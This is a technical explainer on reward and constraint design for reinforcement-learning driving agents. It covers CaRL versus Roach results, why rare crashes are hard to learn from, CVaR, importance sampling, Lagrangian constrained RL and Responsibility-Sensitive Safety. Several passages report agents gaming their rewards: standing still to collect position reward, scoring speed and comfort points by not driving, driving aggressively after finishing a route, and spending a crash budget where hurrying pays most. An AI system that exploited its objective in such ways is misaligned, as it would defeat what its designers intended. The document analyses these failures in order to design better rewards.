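The mini-batch size, the number of simulated steps that the learning algorithm uses for each update, also affected results differently under the two rewards. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the CARLA driving score across five training runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
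| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With larger batches, agents trained on Roach's reward stood still on many routes, collecting reward for correct position and direction while giving up reward for speed. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger batches make training smoother and therefore more likely to settle on a mediocre solution. With each reward at its better batch size, CaRL leads by only 4 points, which is small relative to the variation between runs. More importantly, CaRL improved with large batches, which developers need to train efficiently on many simulators at once.

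### CaRL's results in CARLA and nuPlan

With 300 million training samples, CaRL reached a driving score of 64 on the Longest6 v2 routes in CARLA. Roach scored 22 with its original settings, and PDM-Lite scored 73. CaRL's pedestrian collision rate was 0.01, compared with 0.45 for Roach. CaRL's 42-point lead over Roach is not due to the reward alone, because CaRL also used 30 times as many samples and different inputs. Jaeger and colleagues did not report training with Roach's reward at that scale.

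In nuPlan, CaRL scored 91.3 when other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and 90.6 when they reacted. To raise these scores, the team trained a second version on twice as many samples and added separate rewards for speed, comfort and time to collision, weighted in the same ratios as in nuPlan's score. The table shows results with replayed traffic. PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner.

| | Overall score | No-collision gate | Progress | Comfort |
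|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 98.12 | 92.14 | 95.08 |
| CaRL | 91.25 | 97.36 | 94.44 | 89.09 |
| CaRL, tuned to nuPlan | 93.87 | 97.23 | 96.14 | 97.14 |

In published results, the tuned version beat PDM-Closed overall despite a worse collision result. The difference of 0.89 points on the collision gate is equivalent to about ten more zeroed drives out of 1,118. Because the overall score is an average, the tuned version's advantage in progress, worth about 1.25 points after weighting, more than made up for those drives.

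Jaeger and colleagues do not recommend the tuned reward for general use. In early CARLA experiments, it performed worse because agents could earn the points for speed, comfort and time to collision by not driving. In nuPlan, the car starts at the human driver's speed, so agents are less likely to learn this behavior.

### What a crash costs under CaRL

Jaeger and colleagues argue that a perfect drive earns the maximum under both their reward and CARLA's driving score, so learning to maximise one also maximises the other. That is true when a perfect drive is possible, but when an agent must choose between imperfect drives, the result depends on how much it loses by crashing.

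In CaRL, an agent that crashes loses the reward for the rest of the route and a further 1 point. The training routes are 1 kilometre long and worth 100 points, so the 1-point penalty equals the reward for 10 metres of driving. CaRL fails the parked-car test because a car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns 0.

Discounting changes these amounts. CaRL trains at 10 steps per second with a discount factor of 0.99, which reduces a reward 10 seconds away to 37 per cent of its value. The table assumes that the car would otherwise continue at 16.4 kilometres per hour, CaRL's average speed in CARLA, with no soft penalties. The last column gives the highest collision risk at which driving on immediately scores better than waiting 5 seconds and then driving safely. These figures are calculated from the published settings, and Jaeger and colleagues do not report this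 test.

| Route left | Cost of a crash, undiscounted | Cost of a crash, discounted | Risk worth taking to avoid a 5-second wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 m | 91 | 5.6 | 32% |
| 100 m | 11 | 5.1 | 32% |
| 50 m | 6 | 4.0 | 30% |
| 10 m | 2 | 1.9 | 19% |

The agent loses least by crashing near the destination, but it also gains least by hurrying there, so it should accept less risk there than earlier in the route. The larger problem is that discounting makes the agent highly tolerant of risk along the whole route. Without discounting, a short wait would not reduce the agent's reward, so it would have no reason to take any risk to avoid waiting.

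An agent that expects to remain blocked has a stronger incentive to force its way through, because its session ends after 90 seconds and it earns nothing more. With most of the route left, doing so immediately scores better on average than waiting, as long as the chance of a collision is below 82 per cent.

CaRL's low collision rates in CARLA show that it usually avoided such gambles, probably because it could often drive safely without waiting long. But the weakness became clear during training in nuPlan, where drives last 15 seconds even if the agent finishes its route sooner. After finishing, the agent has no more progress to lose by crashing. Jaeger and colleagues found that agents drove aggressively and put less emphasis on avoiding collisions. They added a survival bonus of 0.4 points per step, or 60 points over a full drive, and reduced the original reward to 40 per cent of its value.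 A crash after 5 seconds now forfeits 40 points of the bonus, but a crash in the last second forfeits at most 4.

A larger final penalty, T, would be the same however much time or distance was left. With most of the route left, T would have to be about 175 instead of 1 to reduce the acceptable risk for avoiding a 5-second wait to 1 per cent. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small so that an agent that still crashes often is not penalised for starting to drive.

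## Why rare catastrophes are hard to learn from

A training algorithm estimates the expected return from a limited number of sessions. When crashes are rare, most of those estimates include no crash, so an agent can learn to drive as if the crash penalty were zero, even if the designer has set the penalty correctly.

### The variance argument

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) illustrates the problem using the example of an agent learning to overtake. A session without an accident scores between −1 and 1, depending on whether the agent overtakes and how smoothly. An accident scores −K. As with the break-even penalty, the agent accepts more accidents if it can complete enough extra overtakes as a result, so K must be much larger than 1/p to keep the accident probability down to p. For an accident probability of one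 in a billion, K must be far above a billion.

A penalty of that size makes the return very noisy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is at least

p × K² − (p × K + 1 − p)²

which is close to p × K² when p is small and K is much larger than 1/p.

Suppose the probability of a crash in a session, p, is 1 in 1,000,000 and the crash penalty, K, is 10 million points. The mean loss from crashes is then 10 points per session, with a variance of about 100 million and a standard deviation of about 10,000 points. The typical error of an average over N sessions is 10,000/√N points. Estimating the mean loss to within 1 point therefore takes about 100 million sessions, of which about 100 contain a crash. At one minute per session, that is 190 years of driving.

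Raising K does not reduce the number of sessions needed, because it increases the mean loss and the standard deviation by the same factor. With K at 100 million, the mean loss is 100 points and the standard deviation is 100,000, so estimating the mean to within 10 per cent still takes 100 million sessions.

Minor errors are much easier to learn from than rare catastrophes. Suppose a crash carries a penalty of 10 million points, and one policy crashes once in a million sessions while another crashes twice. Their mean losses are 10 and 20 points per session, but each policy must drive about 12 million sessions before the difference is twice its standard error. If the policies also differ by 1 point in mean comfort penalties, with a standard deviation of 2 points per session, each needs only 32 sessions to measure that difference equally well.

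The noise directly affects policy gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms that adjust the probability of each action according to the return of the session in which the agent took it. In Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' merging task, a session contains about 250 decisions, so a return of −10 million counts against all of them, including the harmless ones. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from every return, such as an estimate of the average, but subtracting an average of −10 still leaves the crash at −9,999,990. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that the baseline also becomes hard to estimate.

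They also point out that an agent needs 1/p sessions on average to experience one accident, and treat this as a minimum for any algorithm that learns from the expected return. They therefore leave safety to a planner with fixed rules, outside the learned part of the system. But the 1/p minimum applies only if hazards are as rare in training as in ordinary traffic and the agent learns about danger only from accidents. A simulator can make hazards more frequent, and a penalty for near misses gives the agent information before any accident.

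*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) extends the argument to deep learning in general. It compares a training signal calculated from all the data with one calculated only from safety-critical events. If those events make up one part in a million of the data, the variance of the first signal is at least a million times that of the second. The proof assumes that ordinary data contributes nothing to the signal on average. That is plausible for a program that learns to cause crashes in tests, but a driving agent also learns about progress and comfort from ordinary data. Liu and Feng also observe that as an agent becomes safer, it produces fewer dangerous events to learn from. This observation doesn't depend on the proof's assumption.

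### Batches, clipping and averages

Training algorithms usually update a policy after each batch of sessions. With 10,000 sessions per batch and a crash rate of one in a million, about 99 per cent of batches contain no crash. In those batches, the agent loses points only for minor errors, so the updates favour reducing them even if the crash risk rises slightly. In most of the remaining batches, a single crash raises the mean loss to 1,000 points per session, a hundred times the true figure. The updates may be right on average, but the agent can drift towards riskier driving for a long time between crashes, and one very large update can disrupt behaviour unrelated to the crash.

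Engineers can limit such shocks by clipping, which replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit. Clipping also changes the implied exchange rate. If the software clips every reward at −100, a crash subtracts at most 100 points, however large a penalty the designer set. That is far below the break-even penalty of about 8,008 in the earlier example, so the hurried policy scores higher than the patient one.

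Clipping does less harm when the quantity has natural limits. For example, *ScenePilot* (2026) describes a network that learns to predict how much danger a car is in from values clipped to between 0 and 1. Dividing every reward by 10,000 instead of clipping would keep the penalties in proportion, but a 1-point penalty for hard braking would shrink to 0.0001, and the agent might learn little about comfort.

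Many algorithms also train a network to predict the return from each situation. Suppose one parked van in 10,000 hides a child about to run out, and hitting the child loses 10 million points. If the agent never slows down, the mean loss is 1,000 points per van. After passing 1,000 vans, however, the agent has a 90 per cent chance of having met no child, in which case its data contain no loss from which the network could learn. After the first child appears, the network may predict a large loss for every van, because one example is not enough to learn which details matter, such as a pair of feet visible under the van.

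### Forgetting a danger

An agent can also learn to avoid a danger and later forget it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues studied this in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016). They used deep Q-networks, which predict the return of each available action and usually choose the best. These networks train on a store of recent experience called a replay buffer. At 10 steps per second, a buffer of a million steps holds about 28 hours of driving. Once the agent has driven that long without a crash, the buffer contains no crashes. The network keeps changing as it trains, and without crashes in the data it can start predicting high returns for dangerous actions again. A larger crash penalty does not help, because the penalty is removed from the buffer along with the crash.

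Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simple game in which a player on a hill earns more points the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. A network trained on the game quickly learned to keep the player on the hill. With further training, it began to always move the player uphill, and the player fell again.

Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts the probability F of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. The agent then trains on

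reward − λ × F

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second network has permanent stores of dangerous and safe situations, and takes half of its training examples from each. It can store every dangerous situation because catastrophes are rare.

In the hill game, agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Lipton and colleagues also tried training an ordinary network, without a fear network, more often on stored catastrophes and found no improvement. On the video game Seaquest, intrinsic fear raised the score but left the rate of lost lives about the same. The researchers suggest that the agent may have traded lives for points.

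The warning also has to come early enough. When balancing a pole on a cart, some agents kept failing if the fear network predicted danger only five steps ahead, because by then it was too late to recover. Lipton and colleagues therefore used 20 steps. A car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 19 steps of 0.1 seconds to stop.

The theory behind the fear penalty assumes that the best policy rarely enters a dangerous situation. If it enters one with probability at most ε, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty lowers the average return by at most λ × ε. The assumption is doubtful for driving, since a car on a two-lane road is often within two seconds of a possible head-on collision.

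These experiments used small games and an older algorithm, but later driving research uses a similar idea. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a CARLA task in which a parked truck hides a hazard. When the agent's own policy is unreliable in a high-fear situation, an expert policy trained on human demonstrations and corrections guides the agent. The developers report safer driving without a substantial loss of efficiency. The expert policy provides information about the hazard that the agent would otherwise have to learn from crashes.

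### Scoring the worst share of outcomes

An average also doesn't show how losses are distributed. A mean loss of 10 points per session could come from braking hard ten times in every session or from one disaster in a million sessions. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) gives this as a reason to train driving agents on the worst outcomes instead of the mean.

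The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst share of outcomes. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it for a loss X as

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≥ F⁻¹(1 − α)]

where α is the share, such as 1 per cent, and F⁻¹(1 − α) is the loss at the edge of that share. If many sessions tie at the edge, only enough of them count to make up the share. For returns, where higher is better, CVaR is the mean of the lowest returns.

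With K at 1,000, the hurried and patient policies from the earlier example, which crash once in 1,000 and once in a million sessions, score as follows:

| Policy | Mean return | Mean of worst 1% | Mean of worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 97 | −2 | −902 |
| Patient | 89.999 | 89.9 | 89 |

In 100,000 sessions, the hurried policy's worst 1 per cent consists of 100 crashes at −902 points and 900 ordinary sessions at 98 points, for an overall average of −2. The patient policy therefore ranks first by CVaR, although it ranks second by mean score.

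CVaR still requires a crash penalty, K. As long as crashes are rarer than α and ordinary sessions all score the same, using CVaR has the same effect as multiplying K by 1/α. With α at 1 per cent, the break-even penalty falls from about 8,008 to about 80, below which the hurried policy still scores higher. A very small α can also remove the incentive to crash less often. If α is 0.01 per cent, a policy that crashes once in 1,000 sessions scores no worse than one that crashes once in 9,000, because the worst 0.01 per cent of sessions are all crashes under both policies.

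CVaR also needs examples of the outcomes it measures. In a batch of 10,000 sessions from the patient policy, the worst 1 per cent is the 100 sessions with the most hard braking and other minor errors, usually with no crash among them. Training on these sessions makes the worst ordinary drives smoother but teaches the agent nothing about crashes. CVaR training also uses the data less efficiently, because the other 9,900 sessions mainly help to set the cutoff for the worst 1 per cent. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) cites at least two earlier papers on making CVaR training more sample-efficient.

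The measure is more useful when an agent applies it to individual decisions. In distributional reinforcement learning, a network predicts the range of possible returns from an action. If a collision loses 100 points and, as in the earlier example, a child at the kerb has a 4 per cent chance of running out, an agent that maximises the mean does not brake. An agent that uses CVaR does, because not braking loses an average of 40 points in the worst 10 per cent of outcomes, while hard braking loses 5. It can do this only if enough children have run out in training for the network to predict the 4 per cent chance.

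The designer must also choose α. In *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) criticise the common practice of training with a fixed or randomly chosen α and adjusting it by hand when the agent is in use. They object that the agent then faces risk preferences it did not train for. Their method trains on a wider variety of preferences, then selects a cautious policy by planning for the worst of them.

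### Making crashes frequent and reweighting them

A simulator can make dangerous events more frequent. Importance sampling corrects for the change by weighting each event:

weight = probability in ordinary traffic / probability in the altered simulation

The crash in the earlier example has a probability of one in a million and a penalty of 10 million points. If the simulation makes it happen once in 1,000 sessions, each crash has a weight of 1/1,000 and counts as a loss of 10,000 points. The mean loss is still 10, but the standard deviation falls from 10,000 to about 316. Estimating the mean to within 1 point now takes about 100,000 sessions instead of 100 million. This is an ideal case, because every crash has the same weight.

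*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) tested the method on a simulated 2-kilometre stretch of a Californian highway. The test car drove among five others that imitated recorded human drivers. A search algorithm simulated 5,000 drives, picked out roughly the most dangerous 1 per cent, shifted the starting conditions and driving styles towards those of the dangerous drives, and repeated this 100 times. The algorithm learned to box in the test car and make the vehicles behind it about 20 per cent faster.

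The altered traffic produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling. For an event with a probability of about 1 in 100,000, ordinary sampling with 100,000 drives gave an estimate of 20 in a million, with a standard error of 14.1. Importance sampling with the same number of drives gave an estimate of 19.8, with a standard error of 8.9. Importance sampling gave no improvement for a more common event, with a probability of nearly 2 in 1,000. The search also used 500,000 drives, so the method saves few drives unless the event is very rare or testers can reuse the altered traffic.

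Importance sampling becomes harder in long, complicated scenes, because the weight of a scene is the product of the weights of all its altered choices. If the simulation makes each of ten manoeuvres ten times as likely, a scene that contains all ten has a weight of one ten-billionth. Other scenes may have very large weights, and a few of them can dominate the estimate.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) address this by altering traffic only at selected moments. They train a network to control the vehicles around the car under test, and discard training data from moments when a crash is unlikely to follow soon. In a first experiment, the network earned 20 points for making the car crash and nothing otherwise. Discarding these moments removed 99.3 per cent of the steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while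 one trained on all the data made no progress.

For the main test, they trained the network to make the crash-rate estimate as precise as possible, not simply to cause crashes. In each test, the car drove 400 metres on a simulated two-lane highway. It crashed in 0.158 of every million tests in ordinary traffic and about 3,210 of every million in altered traffic. The weights brought the estimate back to the ordinary rate. Reaching the chosen precision took 190 million ordinary tests, or 76 million kilometres, but only about 91,000 altered tests, or 36,000 kilometres.

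Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic, not the car, so these results concern measurement. Training a driving agent on such hazards can change the effective penalty for a crash. Suppose the child at the kerb runs out in 40 per cent of simulated encounters instead of 4 per cent. Without reweighting, the agent loses 40 points on average by not braking, as it would at the original rate if K were ten times larger. That may be a welcome correction, but the effective penalty then depends on how much the simulation exaggerates each hazard, and hazards left out of the simulation carry no penalty in training.

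Evidence that such training improves driving is still modest. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) compares agents trained on replayed traffic, on adversarial traffic designed to cause crashes, and on adversarial scenes limited to solvable ones. In one set of test scenes, the results were:

| Training traffic | Crash rate | Route completion |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed | 18.65% ± 2.70 | 73.69% |
| Adversarial | 15.95% ± 1.30 | 75.73% |
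| Adversarial, solvable only | 14.79% ± 2.57 | 77.84% |

The agent trained on solvable scenes also needed 27 per cent fewer steps than the other adversarially trained agent to bring its crash rate below 16 per cent. However, the error margins overlap, and even the best agent crashed in more than one test in seven. The experiment therefore supports using adversarial traffic to reduce frequent crashes, but does not show that it reduces crashes that happen once in a million drives.

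Other work tries to make the hazards more representative. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) warns that adversarial training can bias an agent towards worst-case scenes. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) limits the adversary's budget, so it has to save its interventions for the few moments when they matter most. *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models risky road users on records of real crashes, and *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) also uses crash records to guide its simulation. Realism also matters for the weights, because their accuracy depends on the model of ordinary traffic.

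Developers can also look for rare events in recorded driving. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) ranks recordings by how unusual the human driver's actions were, so that an agent trains more often on emergency braking and sharp swerves. This method can miss dangers that the driver didn't notice. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that learning from crashes alone is statistically inefficient and that crash prediction must also learn from what did not happen. It also warns that a model can do well on substitute measures and still fail on the rarest cases.

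### How many clean miles are enough?

Testers face the same scarcity when they try to verify that a finished agent is safe. Suppose it completes n independent trials without a crash. The 95 per cent upper bound on its crash probability p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred test drives without a crash therefore rule out only crash rates above about 3 per cent. Even zero collisions across the roughly 12,000 scenes in NAVSIM's standard test set would not rule out a collision rate of one in 4,000 similar scenes.

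Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no higher, an agent must drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need almost 14 years to cover that distance. If one fatal crash occurs, the required distance rises to about 470 million miles.

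A safe agent can easily fail this test. The table shows the chance of driving 300 million miles without a fatal crash.

| Agent's true fatal crash rate | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 5% |
| Half the human rate | 22% |
| One-tenth of the human rate | 74% |

Measuring the crash rate takes even longer than bounding it. O'Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring an event of probability p to within a relative error of ε takes about 1/(p × ε²) ordinary trials. At one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an estimate to within 10 per cent takes about 10 billion miles. Every software update changes the policy, so miles driven by the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one. Simulated miles are cheaper, but they only bound the crash rate in simulated traffic.

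Testing individual hazards instead of whole journeys requires less driving but still many trials. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) models a car whose driving policy sometimes fails in hazardous situations. In the worst case modelled, a car with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ has a more than 3 per cent chance of an accident within 9,100 hours, a little over a year of continuous driving. According to the study, a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ is very challenging to demonstrate. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating it would take three million independent trials without a failure.

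Less severe crashes provide evidence much sooner. Feng and colleagues put the crash rate of average American drivers at 1.9 per million miles, so about 1.6 million miles without a crash would support a claim that an agent matches that rate. The same claim about fatal crashes requires roughly 190 times as much driving. But estimating fatal crashes from minor ones assumes that the agent's crashes are no more severe than those of human drivers. An agent trained with a flat collision penalty has no incentive to slow down before an unavoidable impact, so a larger share of its crashes could be fatal.

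## Limits on risk and hard checks on actions

Raising the crash penalty lowers the crash rate, but the size of the drop depends on which policies the agent can learn. A designer can instead choose the crash rate and let the algorithm work out the penalty. The reward then covers only progress, comfort and other ordinary aims, and a separate total, called the cost, counts the harm.

### A limit in place of a penalty

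A constrained Markov decision process is the problem of finding the policy π that will

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected total cost of a session, and d is the limit. "Cost" has a narrower meaning here than in motion planning, where it covers everything the planner minimises. If each crash has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, J_C is the average number of crashes per session. A problem can have several limits. *CRLLK* (Gao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) sets two for a small robot car, one on its average distance from the lane centre and one on collisions per session.

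Without a crash penalty, the hurried policy from the earlier example earns 98 points per session and crashes once in 1,000 sessions. The patient policy earns 90 points and crashes once in 1,000,000. If the limit is one crash in 10,000 sessions, only the patient policy meets it.

### How the algorithm finds the price

The Lagrangian method, a widely used way to solve such problems, turns the limit back into a penalty. It looks for the policy that maximises

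J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a number that the algorithm adjusts during training. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent drives a batch of sessions, and the algorithm averages their costs to estimate J_C.
2. The algorithm changes the multiplier to max(0, λ + α × (J_C − d)), where α sets the size of the change. The multiplier rises if the agent is over the limit and falls if it is under.
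3. The agent trains on its reward minus λ times the cost.

Suppose α is 1 million, and each round finds the best policy for the current λ and measures its crash rate exactly. With λ at 0, the agent learns the hurried policy. Its crash rate is 0.0009 above the limit, so λ rises by 900 points per round. After nine rounds, λ is 8,100 and the patient policy scores higher. That policy's crash rate is 0.000099 below the limit, so λ falls by 99 points to 8,001, and the hurried policy is best again. After that, λ moves up and down around 8,008, the break-even penalty for these two policies.

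The multiplier is therefore an implied exchange rate that the algorithm finds. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) likewise compares multipliers to penalty coefficients. The designer no longer has to guess the rate, but the agent still uses it to trade crashes against minor errors.

The crash penalty λ also depends on which policies the agent can learn. The third policy from the earlier example makes five minor errors per session and crashes once in 100,000 sessions. If the agent can learn it too, λ settles around 3,030 instead of 8,008, while the average crash rate stays at one in 10,000 sessions. If the penalty were fixed, the crash rate would depend on the available policies instead.

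Constrained policy optimisation, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, considers only small changes to the current policy and does not carry a multiplier over from round to round. It makes the change with the best estimated reward that keeps the estimated cost within the limit. If no such change exists, it reduces the cost first. Zheng and Gu (2024) explain in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving* that an update can still exceed the limit, because the method replaces the true reward and cost with simpler approximations.

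### A limit is a budget

The best result under the limit is not the patient policy. An agent can score more by choosing at random, before each session, whether to hurry. If it hurries in a share w of its sessions, it meets the limit exactly when

w × 0.001 + (1 − w) × 0.000001 = 0.0001

which gives w = 0.099. The agent hurries in about 10 per cent of its sessions and earns 90.8 points on average instead of 90. Over a million sessions, it crashes 100 times, whereas the patient policy would crash once. In return, it makes about 793,000 fewer minor errors. The training rounds described above lead to the same proportion, because the hurried policy is best in about one round in ten.

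The same happens whenever extra risk brings extra reward. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) analyses the point at which the multiplier stops changing. If the multiplier is positive at that point, the average cost equals the limit. A designer who sets the limit at one crash in 10,000 sessions because that is the worst tolerable rate will therefore get that rate on average.

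The agent stays below the limit only if moving closer to it would not increase its reward. One of Gao and colleagues' agents averaged 3.1 centimetres from the lane centre under a limit of 5 centimetres, presumably because drifting further would not have helped it cover more distance.

An expected-cost limit also does not control where the agent takes its risks. The agent gains most by hurrying where a given amount of crash risk saves the most points. If traffic is slow near a school and clear elsewhere, the agent may gain most by hurrying near the school.

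One remedy is to set the limit at the crash rate the designer wants, not the highest rate the designer would accept. Another is to keep a crash penalty in the reward. With a penalty of 50,000 points, the patient policy already scores higher than the hurried one, so the agent has no reason to use up the budget, and λ falls to zero. The limit then affects the policy only if the penalty is too small.

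### Limits on averages, sessions and situations

Designers can apply a limit to something other than the average. In the table, C is the total cost of one session.

| Limit | Condition | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Average | E[C] ≤ d | a few sessions with costs far above d |
| Probability | P(C > d) ≤ δ | any cost, however large, in a share δ of sessions |
| Every session | C ≤ d | a cost of d in each session |
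| Every situation | expected future cost ≤ d from each situation | a risk of d in each situation |

A limit of 25 on the average penalty per session allows one session in four to reach 100, if the others have no penalty. Tetteh and Fleming trained agents with this limit in MetaDrive, using the Lagrangian method with PPO, a common policy gradient algorithm. In the setting with the densest traffic and largest map, the penalty exceeded 25 in 39.2 per cent of test sessions and 100 in 31.6 per cent. The average must therefore have been above 31.6, so the agents also failed to meet the limit on the average.

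Limiting the total penalty in each session prevents the agent from making up for a terrible drive with several good ones. The agent's description of its surroundings can include how much of the limit remains, so that it can drive more carefully as it nears the limit. A per-session limit suits penalties that accumulate gradually, such as those for seconds spent too close to another car. It suits crashes less well, because any limit below one crash per session amounts to a ban on crashing.

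*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* describes a method that gives each situation its own multiplier, λ(s), instead of using one for the whole drive. In the earlier example, a child at the kerb has a 4 per cent chance of running out. If the limit applies only to average risk, an agent can pass the child without braking when such encounters are rare enough, but a limit of 1 per cent in every situation forces it to brake. The risks still add up across encounters, so an agent that takes a 1 per cent risk in each of twenty has an 18 per cent chance of hitting someone.

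### Limits that the agent cannot meet

With the obvious limit of zero (d = 0), the multiplier λ can rise but never fall, because the cost is never negative. If some crashes are unavoidable, for instance because other drivers make mistakes, λ keeps growing until almost any risk outweighs the reward for driving.

Developers often cap the multiplier λ to prevent this. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a collision limit of zero with such a cap, in a simulation that does not appear to involve road driving. Once λ reaches the cap, the method becomes ordinary training with a fixed penalty, which the designer set by choosing the cap.

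A limit may make training unstable even if the agent can meet it. In the example, a developer who stops training at an arbitrary round gets either the patient policy or the hurried one, which crashes at ten times the permitted rate. Policies that can change gradually should swing less, but Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) warn of oscillation when the learning rates are badly chosen, in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*.

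*Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) reports that two vehicle controllers trained with the Lagrangian method swung back and forth in their behaviour. When a controller broke its safety limit, the multiplier grew quickly. The multiplier also scales the policy updates, so the updates became very large and caused the swings. The experiment used a single random seed, so it is unclear how often this happens.

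Zheng and Gu reduce the problem by changing the multiplier more slowly than the policy, which gives the policy time to adapt to each new value. But the agent can then stay over the limit for longer. Gao and colleagues update the multiplier and policy at the same time because they consider the slower scheme too computationally demanding with a detailed simulator.

### Limits that the algorithm cannot measure

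Because crash data are scarce, a limit is as hard to enforce as a penalty. In a batch of 1,000 sessions, the lowest nonzero crash rate the algorithm can measure is one in 1,000, which is ten times the limit in the example. The hurried policy has a 37 per cent chance of completing the batch without a crash, and the multiplier then falls even though the policy is far over the limit.

Counting near misses gives the algorithm more data, but the limit then applies to near misses. It limits crashes only to the extent that near misses and crashes are correlated.

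The agent cannot tell from an average, even an accurate one, which situation was dangerous. Tetteh and Fleming tried to provide earlier warning by adding scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a written description, such as a car about to hit a barrier. The algorithm averaged these scores over each session before adjusting the multiplier. Averaging discards the order of events, so by their analysis even a perfect warning would lose its timing. In tests on a simulated racetrack, the scores did not rise before collisions, so there was no warning even before averaging.

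Agents usually learn how risky a situation is from a second network that predicts future harm. If its predictions are too low for an unusual scene, the agent will take the risk while appearing to respect the limit.

### Learned goals and a fixed planner

A hard check removes a dangerous action from the agent's choices, however much reward the action would bring. The designer then doesn't need to set a penalty for that danger, because the agent uses the reward only to choose among the remaining actions.

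In the system that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2016, the learned part gives a fixed planner what they call Desires: a target speed, a position across the road and a label for every other vehicle. The label determines whether the car gives way to that vehicle, goes ahead of it or keeps its distance.

The planner turns these goals into penalties and searches for the path with the lowest total penalty over the next second. For example, a car that gives way should reach the point where the paths cross at least 0.5 seconds after the other vehicle. If it would arrive only 0.2 seconds later, the path receives a penalty of 0.3. The planner can trade these penalties against each other, but it rejects any path that leaves the road or comes close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same time. A badly chosen goal may therefore make the car drive awkwardly, but it should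 not cause a collision.

The team tried the system on a double merge, where cars from two roads have to cross into each other's lanes. They call the test a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment because it relied on proprietary software and data. They give no collision rates.

Finding a collision-free path for one second also doesn't guarantee that one will exist for the following second. A car travelling at 16 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs two seconds and 16 metres to stop. If the car is still travelling at 16 metres per second when its one-second path ends 10 metres behind a stationary truck, every path the planner considers next will end in a collision.

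### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The same three researchers addressed this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS is a set of rules for how much room a car must leave so that it can still avoid causing a collision. The rule for following another car assumes a bad case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates throughout its response time and only then brakes, perhaps gently. The minimum distance is

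d_min = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

or zero if the result is negative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r, v_f | speeds of the rear and front cars | 20 m/s each |
| ρ | response time of the rear car | 1 s |
| a | highest acceleration of the rear car while responding | 2 m/s² |
| b_min | braking that the rear car is sure to apply | 4 m/s² |
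| b_max | hardest braking by the front car | 8 m/s² |

The rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres while responding and reaches 22 metres per second. It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The minimum distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres, a gap of 2.8 seconds.

When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder after its response time. RSS has similar rules for sideways distance, right of way and limited visibility. If every road user followed these rules and the assumptions held, no collisions would occur. Other drivers may not follow them, so RSS guarantees only that the car will not be responsible for a collision. Another car could still hit it.

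The result depends heavily on the chosen values. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 8 metres per second squared instead of 4, the minimum distance falls from 56.5 to 26.25 metres. A designer can therefore speed up traffic by assuming harder braking, so the trade-off between safety and progress is now set by the constants in the formula instead of the reward.

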